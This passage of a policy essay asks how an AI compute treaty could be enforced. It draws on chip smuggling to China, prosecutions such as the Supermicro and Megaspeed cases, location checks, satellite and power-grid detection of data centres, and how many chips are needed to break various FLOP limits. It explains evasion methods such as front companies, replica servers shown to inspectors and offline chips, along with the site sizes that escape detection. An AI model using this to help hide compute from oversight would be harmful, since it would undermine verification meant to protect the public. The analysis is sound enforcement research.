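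That advantage shrinks if a treaty sets a low limit. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would take about a month on 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed. With cooling, they would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, as much as a fairly small mine. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 500 times as much computing. The survival of hidden mines in China is therefore a worse sign for enforcing a low limit than for enforcing one at the frontier.

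Miners can also sell their cryptocurrency immediately, anonymously and anywhere in the world. A trained model earns nothing until someone uses it, and a company that offered a powerful model to the public would have to explain where it came from. But a government agency or criminal group that wanted the model for its own use would never need to advertise it.

Punitive electricity prices would work much less well against AI training than against mining. An H100 and its cooling use about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $1,200 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip costs about $31,000. Sichuan's surcharge of 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour would add about $3,400 a year. That would ruin a miner, but a developer determined to train a forbidden model could afford it.

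Evidence is also easier to get against miners than against AI developers. A specialised mining machine has no other use, so an inspector who finds one running knows it is mining. An inspector who finds an AI chip running would need access to software or records to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Miners can more easily switch everything off during an inspection, though, because they lose only the income from those hours. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, but leaving thousands of expensive chips idle costs far more.

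## Smuggled AI chips: an existing black market in compute

American export controls restrict the hardware itself, whereas China's mining ban left the machines legal and forbade one use of them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and the department restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then sold almost $18 billion worth of another substitute, the H20, before the department restricted it in April 2025. The department lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, but not its newest generation, Blackwell.

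Chinese developers had good reason to want the banned chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that the best banned chip was about seven times as good for AI training as the best chip that companies could legally export to China, and two or three times as good as the best Chinese chip.

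Smuggling grew quickly. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought that smugglers who made a concerted effort would have about an even chance of getting more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. They later estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in that year.

### Estimating the size of the trade

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

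Epoch estimated this quantity in two ways and combined the results. One estimate starts with chips diverted from legal trade. Epoch added up the cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had made public and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The median result was about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

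The other calculation starts with sellers inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It allowed for larger sales while the H20 was restricted, and added roughly a fifth for chips that buyers import directly. This gave a median of about 700,000 and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

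Most of the uncertainty in the first calculation comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch uses a median of about 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total smuggled would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.3 million at 10 percent, and about 160,000 at 80 percent.

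Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch argues that investigators are likely to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible for large companies with bank records, but less so for a small seller who deals in a few dozen chips.

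The two calculations roughly agree, but they are not independent, because they share several cases and both draw much of their evidence from journalists. Epoch also combined them by averaging random draws, which narrows the interval and raises the median. The true uncertainty may therefore be somewhat larger than the published range suggests.

CNAS and ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, have made similar estimates. The table gives medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets, as Epoch reports them.

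| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch's chip counts are 24 to 30 percent higher than the others, but its estimates of computing power are 54 percent higher in both years. It assumes that smugglers carried more H100s and fewer of the older A100s in 2024, and that Blackwell chips made up about half the trade in 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS model of vendors, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks.

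### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list. Courts have established only part of what prosecutors and journalists have alleged about them.

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses them of secretly sending billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. The alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion in sales to a company that passed most of the servers on. According to Epoch, the indictment explicitly traces only about $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025.

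Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have been smuggled, or they may still have been in boxes, where chips can spend months before installation. Epoch therefore allowed for anything between zero and 50,000 of them having reached China.

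On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two cases. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman who is also a fugitive. Prosecutors allege that Shao worked with Liaw and Chang to buy servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military, and send them to China. One alleged order, for more than 1,000 servers, went through a front company in Japan, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). The indictment charges the three men but not Megaspeed. It appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic,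 2026).

The new charges make it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. They also raise the possibility that Epoch's total counts some servers twice, because it treats Megaspeed and the Supermicro scheme as separate.

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, is smaller but rests on firmer evidence. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, less than 1 percent of the computing power on its list.

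Other governments have brought cases. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. Taiwan charged nine in August 2026, including one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). US prosecutors have charged three more people over an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026).

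In most known schemes, a front company in a third country buys the chips and re-exports them to China, sometimes under a false description. Grunewald and Fist note that someone can set up such a company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it.

### What Nvidia could see

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. Nvidia usually sells its chips to companies that build servers, which sell to distributors, cloud companies and other buyers. Huang said the chips leaked out through "our customers' customers' customer" and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to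 anyone who would divert them.

Nvidia found warning signs at Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia's inspectors "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but by then it had shipped most or all of the chips in question. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. Prosecutors announced the new charges five days later. Huang also admitted that he had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive and had told neither Nvidia's board nor the government about it. Prosecutors have not charged the former executive.

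The law gives sellers little reason to look beyond their own customers. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. The Commerce Department's guidance requires companies to ask questions when they see red flags and not to avoid the answers, but Grunewald and Fist say officials have been reluctant to penalise companies that did not clearly know of a violation. Like the American drug distributors of the 2000s, each seller sees only part of the trade. But Nvidia has an advantage the distributors lacked, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and can refuse to supply a server builder that won't check its customers.

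### When smuggling stops paying

Epoch's list includes two cases with both a manufacturer's price and a resale price, which make it possible to estimate how much risk a smuggler could afford. Suppose that a smuggler pays C for a cargo, sells it for P if it arrives, and loses everything with probability p. The smuggler breaks even when (1 − p)P = C, or

p = 1 − C/P.

This is the price formula of Becker and colleagues, leaving out the penalty and all costs except the goods themselves. The table applies it to the two chip cases and to a kilogram of cocaine shipped from Colombia to Miami.

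| Cargo | Cost | Resale price | Markup | Break-even chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | 1.3 | 22% |
| About 2,000 chips | about $50 million | $103 million | 2.1 | 51% |
| 1 kg of cocaine | under $1,500 | about $15,000 | over 10 | over 90% |

A cocaine exporter could lose nine cargoes in ten and still recover the cost of the drug, while the seller of the 4,800 chips could not afford to lose one in four. Chip smugglers kept working at such prices, so they presumably expected to lose far fewer than one cargo in four.

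The real limits are probably lower, because smugglers also pay brokers and shippers and risk punishment. If smugglers who were caught faced a penalty worth $100 million on top of losing the goods, the break-even chance of capture for the larger cargo would fall from 22 to 15 percent. The smugglers may also have paid more than the manufacturer's price, especially in the second case, where the cost is only approximate.

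But a higher risk of seizure would not necessarily end the trade, because smugglers could charge more. If they began to lose one cargo in four, they would have to raise the price of the 4,800 chips from $230 million to $240 million, only about 4 percent, to cover the cost of the goods. A buyer with no other source would probably pay that. The buyer in the second case paid about twice the manufacturer's price. If most buyers would do the same, officials would have to intercept about half of all cargoes to make smuggling unprofitable through seizures alone.

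### A small agency with a large job

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the chip controls along with American export rules on many other goods. Its 2024 budget was $191 million, including $55 million for enforcement. The gap between cost and resale price in the two cases above was about $103 million, nearly twice that enforcement budget. Grunewald and Fist estimate that chip smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on their operations as BIS could spend on enforcing the chip controls.

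BIS also had few people in the places where chips went missing. In 2025 it had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think even this would leave the bureau with fewer resources than its work requires.

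American spending on drug enforcement in the late 2000s was more than 500 times the BIS enforcement budget. The cocaine trade survived that very large and sustained effort, but chip smuggling has faced very little enforcement, so its growth is weak evidence about what a well-funded agency could achieve.

### Checking where a chip is

Governments could make up for some of the missing staff by checking chips' locations remotely. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies that quickly can't be in China. A slow reply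 is ambiguous, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about the price of 400 H100s. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told senators Nvidia had deployed a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but Congress had not passed it when Huang testified.

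The checks work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so they would not catch a shipment that disappears on the way to its first data centre. An owner might also interfere with the timing or gain control of one of the servers, and a smuggler can keep the chip disconnected from outside networks. A chip's failure to respond would still be useful evidence if officials knew which chips should respond and who last owned them, but BIS has no central register of chips and their owners.

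Physical inspections can catch chips that never went online, but inspectors have to test the hardware they see. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. An inspection also shows only where the chips are on that day. One broker told reporters about an order for 2,400 H100s so large that Nvidia required an inspection. The chips stayed in a Malaysian data centre for some weeks before going on to China.

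Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check, in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had really gone to China, a request for ten random chips would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one that the company could not produce. If only 5 percent were missing, BIS would need to request about 60 chips for a 95 percent chance of including a missing one. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, and BIS would first have to build the register.

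### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use banned chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. This was generally legal, so Epoch left it out of its estimate. At Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

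Two weeks earlier, the United States had begun to restrict the practice. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is too early to know how well the rule works.

Enforcing it will require different methods from those that catch smugglers. Only data crosses a border, so customs officers can't help, and a location check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia. Officials will depend on cloud companies to identify their customers, but a Chinese developer can rent through a front company as easily as a smuggler can buy through one. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors review how much computing power a cloud company has given each customer, which would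 at least identify small, unknown firms renting thousands of chips.

The rule could also increase smuggling if Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips try to import chips instead. Something similar may have happened in 2025. During the three months or so when the H20 was restricted, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of other AI chips into China, according to the Financial Times. Epoch thinks changes in export controls partly explain why smuggling grew that year, though the supply of chips was growing too.

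### A trade that is legal at its destination

Reselling these chips is not illegal in China, so Chinese police have no ban to enforce. BIS claims authority over American chips wherever they go, but Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit its investigations in China. Vendors can therefore advertise openly. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers on three Chinese websites. Some were probably fake, but few dealers could advertise real cocaine on a major shopping site for long.

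Chip smuggling therefore shows how well border controls work when the destination country does not want to help, but it provides little direct evidence about how well countries could enforce a treaty at home. If China joined a compute treaty and intended to comply, its police could pose as customers, seize vendors' records and search the data centres that bought from them. If Chinese companies could also use lawful chips in monitored facilities, the black market would probably be much smaller than it is today.

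That prediction depends on the Chinese government's commitment and on its control over local officials, some of whom protected cryptocurrency miners. If China signed a treaty but did little to enforce it, the present trade would be a better guide. Even a much smaller trade could defeat a low limit on training. The single order of 2,400 H100s that passed through Malaysia could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two weeks.

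## How easily police could find and count AI hardware

An AI chip carries a serial number, comes from one of a few factories, needs a lot of electricity and works for years, whereas a gram of cocaine looks much like any other and is gone once somebody uses it. Some of the chip's features help police and others help smugglers. How much they help depends on the limit the treaty sets. If a thousand chips could break that limit in a month, police would have to search far more thoroughly than if it took a hundred thousand.

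### Few factories

Police probably wouldn't have to look for secret chip factories, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, where Koopmanschap and Barten see no rival at a comparable scale. As a last resort, governments could cut off the supply of new chips by closing a handful of plants. Methamphetamine ingredients also came from only a few factories, but traffickers switched to other chemicals. There is no equally good substitute for AI chips in training a large AI model.

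A very strict treaty would weaken this advantage. If it banned even small training runs, simpler chips would matter too, and factories for those are easier to build and hide. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect such a factory to be larger than the data centres police would have to find under the same treaty, so hidden data centres would become a problem first.

Because so few companies make AI chips, governments could regulate the chips much as they regulate addictive medicines. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares one such scheme to American rules for the sedative Xanax. Factories and buyers would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell. The essay correctly notes that chip factories are fewer than Xanax factories and belong to bigger companies, and argues that this would make chips easier to regulate.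 But the United States also had few opioid makers, and the government had records of their sales for years before it acted on those records.

### Price per kilogram

Smugglers like goods that are worth a lot for their weight. An H100 on a plug-in card weighs about 1.2 kilograms. Nvidia's DGX H100, a complete server with eight of the chips, weighs about 130 kilograms. The table uses a price of $31,000 per chip and leaves out the server's other parts, so a real server is worth somewhat more than the table shows.

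| Good | Price | Weight | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine landed in Miami | about $15,000 | 1 kg | about $15,000 |
| Cocaine on an American street | over $100,000 | 1 kg | over $100,000 |
| One H100 card | $31,000 | 1.2 kg | about $26,000 |
| Server with eight H100s | $248,000 | 130 kg | about $1,900 |

A loose card is therefore worth more per kilogram than cocaine at the American border, while a server is worth about an eighth as much. At the $40,000 per chip that Astral Codex Ten gives, the card would be worth about $33,000 per kilogram and the server about $2,500.

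Smugglers of AI hardware have the advantage at the border. Even when the chips are built into servers, they are light enough to move without much trouble. A thousand H100s in servers weigh about 16 tons, which one or two lorries could carry, and a single delivery could supply a buyer for years. Cocaine traffickers have to move thousands of tons every year. Finding cocaine is also enough to establish a crime, whereas servers are lawful cargo in most of the world, so a customs officer who finds them still has to work out who is buying them and whether the paperwork is true.

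### Electricity and cooling

Chips are easier to find once they are switched on. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) continuously, nearly all of which turns into heat. They allow one kilowatt per chip, but the true figure is probably nearer 1.4 with cooling included. Observers can recognise a data centre from above by its cooling equipment, but this equipment is more ordinary at smaller sites.

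| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else such equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

The largest site in the table needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd on a satellite image. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

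The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and are much harder to detect below that, but they warn that this figure is based on Clymer's analysis alone. The test shows that outsiders can find sites of that size. Four misses are too few to establish that smaller sites can't be found, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

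Police could also use electricity records to search for AI hardware. A utility can easily see a 10 MW load that hardly changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A 2023 study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it missed many in China. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre of that size. The same study estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW. At that level, a hidden site would also blend in with ordinary businesses, of which the United States alone has millions.

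The two methods work better together, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. Other methods are less useful for searching. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but someone has to place them nearby first. Internet traffic reveals little, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building.

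Koopmanschap and Barten also note that satellites need nobody's permission, but aircraft need access to a country's airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires the utility's help. These requirements are serious obstacles for a foreign government but much smaller ones for a country's own police, who can also visit sites in person. A government looking for hidden chips on its own territory should therefore do better than these estimates suggest, provided that local officials don't falsify the records as they did in Fuzhou.

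### Many chips in one place

Large training runs are much harder to spread among many small sites than cryptocurrency mining is. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, even though it used proper AI chips. Anyone training a frontier model still has to gather a large number of chips, which makes the chips easier for police to find.

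It helps them much less if the treaty sets a low limit. A thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4 is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A buyer who needed a few hundred chips could also put them in one ordinary building and would have no reason to spread them out.

### Repair and ageing

Police would gain some leads when smuggled chips break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware faults. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days. A restart fixes many faults, but the owner would still need spare parts and technicians, who might talk. The owner couldn't safely ask the manufacturer for a replacement under warranty, since the serial number might show where the chip came from. An owner with enough money could,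 however, buy spares at the start.

The ageing of hidden chips gives police limited help if a treaty sets a fixed cap on operations, because an old chip that still works reaches the cap as fast as it did when new. A hidden stock would, however, become a smaller and smaller part of the world's total if lawful production continued. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price of computing power at about 30 percent a year, so after five years the same money buys roughly six times as much.

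Because chips are durable, police also get fewer chances to make arrests. A regular cocaine user has to keep buying, and every sale exposes the dealer to arrest, whereas an AI developer may need to buy chips only once.

### The chips already sold

A treaty could track new chips from the factory, but police would first have to find the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. They call these units chips, but the total matches Epoch's count in H100-equivalents. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

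Many of those 4.5 million were not deliberately hidden. Officials with access to sales records could probably trace most of them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose because it assumes that a single owner has collected every untraced chip. A total of a million is at least believable, since smugglers are thought to have taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

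Knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily tell police where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch had identified the buildings that housed 15 percent of the chips. That work has moved quickly, and Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database of data centres covered 46 percent of operating AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier public dataset that listed more than 500 systems but captured only 10 to 20 percent of capacity. Outside researchers built these lists largely from permits, company documents and satellite images, and mostly looked for big sites whose owners weren't hiding them.

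Documents alone can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite pictures of two very large sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with company announcements and found that they did not always match. Police could demand better documents than researchers can get, but they would still need to look at the buildings.

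Chips that already exist are the smugglers' best advantage, because they left the factory before anyone was required to track them. If every new chip went to a monitored site, that advantage would be temporary, and finding unregistered clusters would be one large job at the start of the treaty rather than a permanent effort like cocaine enforcement.

### Sites that someone is hiding

All these estimates of what police could find assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. An owner can disguise a building's purpose or avoid the public electricity grid, as some Chinese miners did after 2021. Each measure costs money and usually involves more people, any of whom might report it. Whistleblowers may therefore matter most when satellites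 miss a site, although a small site has fewer employees who could report it.

Nobody has studied active concealment of data centres in much depth, and Koopmanschap and Barten list this among their paper's limitations. They also assume that governments carry out the measures properly, and they don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's police work or what should happen after someone finds a violation. Legal and commercial obstacles may limit detection before technical ones do. For example, police could find a small site by examining every firm's electricity use, but not where a court forbids the search.

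### How the limit decides the size of the search

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones alone. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in these facilities until more automatic checks were ready.

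These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would forbid companies from repeating the training of models they have already released. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

The time needed to reach a limit is

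time = limit / (number of chips × useful speed of each chip).

An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed. A thousand of them can do 4 × 10^17 per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table gives the same calculation for other sites and limits.

| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
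|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

The smallest site that police have to find grows in proportion to the compute limit. A developer willing to wait a year could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP with about 79 chips, which cost some $2.5 million and fit in a shipping container. Breaking a limit of 10^25 would take about 790 chips. Breaking a limit of 10^27 would take about 79,000, nearly eight times the size at which satellites still work well for finding sites.

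Police can't rely on finding the building to detect a run of 10^24 FLOP. The 16-chip rule proposed by Scher and colleagues partly solves this, because 16 chips would need about five years to reach that banned level. Police would enforce the rule by tracing chips, with help from intelligence agencies. But 16 chips can reach 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold for monitoring under the draft, in 18 days, so small owners could cross it unnoticed. A smaller allowance would narrow this gap but bring many more universities and small firms under inspection.

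The rule also makes the black market central to enforcement. A dealer could put a customer over the limit by selling them 20 chips, a tiny sale compared with the shipments American prosecutors have pursued so far. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft treaty and one other include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. National police forces would need investigators who can follow sales of a few dozen chips as well as those worth billions of dollars.

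### Looser limits

Two other proposals would spare police much of this effort. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, set their bans at 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary. That is about twice the computation used to train Grok 4. A hidden group of 1,000 chips would need decades to reach that limit.

Both proposals also limit how fast a system may run. Miotti and colleagues would ban systems above 10^19 FLOP per second, which is about 10,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed. Aguirre's ceiling is 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Police have a fair chance of finding systems this large, at least when nobody has tried very hard to hide them.

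Below their bans, however, both proposals require licences for training above 10^25 FLOP and for systems above a certain speed. Miotti's threshold is 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, and Aguirre's is 10^18, or about 1,000. To enforce the licensing, officials would again have to look for sites the size of a container or a supermarket. A missed site would do less harm than under the stricter draft, because an unlicensed owner of 100 chips would still need centuries to reach the banned level.

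A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it also permits far more powerful systems. If training at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP could already be catastrophic, an enforceable limit of 10^27 FLOP would still allow it.

### Could inspectors account for 98.5 percent of the chips?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. They take joint charge of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, says the project expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It adds that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in audited sites.

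Those are different claims, and the plan's modelling supports only the first. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the project, quotes the supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The headline figure presumably comes from subtracting the upper estimate from 100 percent, which leaves 98.6 percent.

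In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it still had that share in 2029, it would have about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Diverted share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute | Share of China's compute that inspectors could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
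| 0.1% | 200,000 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.75% (the median) | 1.5 million | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 14% | 86% |

On these assumptions, the claim about China holds only near the favourable end of the range. It would be more accurate if China's share of the world's chips grew. The project also says its staff had different intuitions about covert projects and its estimates remain very uncertain.

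Owners are known for 78 percent of today's chips and locations for perhaps half. That is far short of 98.5 percent, but it doesn't rule that figure out. If the world's stock grew from 20 million chips to 200 million, nine-tenths of them would have been sold after 2025, and governments could track those from the factory. Even if the 4.5 million chips with no identified owner were never found, they would make up only about 2 percent of the total. But someone would have to start tracking new chips soon, well before the deal that Plan A imagines for the end of the decade.

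Police could also find a high percentage of the chips and still miss a large number. If 1.5 million H100-equivalents could work together, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour and 10^27 in 19 days. At 10,000 per site, they would fill 150 buildings, and it is very unlikely that all of these would stay secret for long. But any one of them could break the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues in three days.

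Plan A can tolerate some hidden AI hardware because it aims to keep any secret project far behind the lawful ones. In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team wrote that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The team gives it about a 10 percent chance of secretly reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040. They put the chance that the deal collapses or is seriously weakened at around 50 percent.

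Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan depends more on trust than its supporters suggest. Each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, and many of the systems needed for verification don't exist yet. Production records would partly solve the problem of trusting declarations. If Nvidia and TSMC can list every chip they have made, inspectors can ask for the ones that nobody declared, which spot checks on declared chips could never reveal. The method works less well for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, because the United States would have to trust records that the Chinese government could alter.

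In these estimates, a government runs the covert project, and its police would presumably help hide it. Private smugglers working against their own government should find it harder to hide that many chips. Yet the chips thought to have been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 came to about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, twice the top of Plan A's range. American enforcement was weak during that period and Chinese police had no reason to look for the chips, whereas Plan A's estimate assumes that the United States carries out its part competently.

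## Who would buy illegal compute, and what changes as less of it is needed

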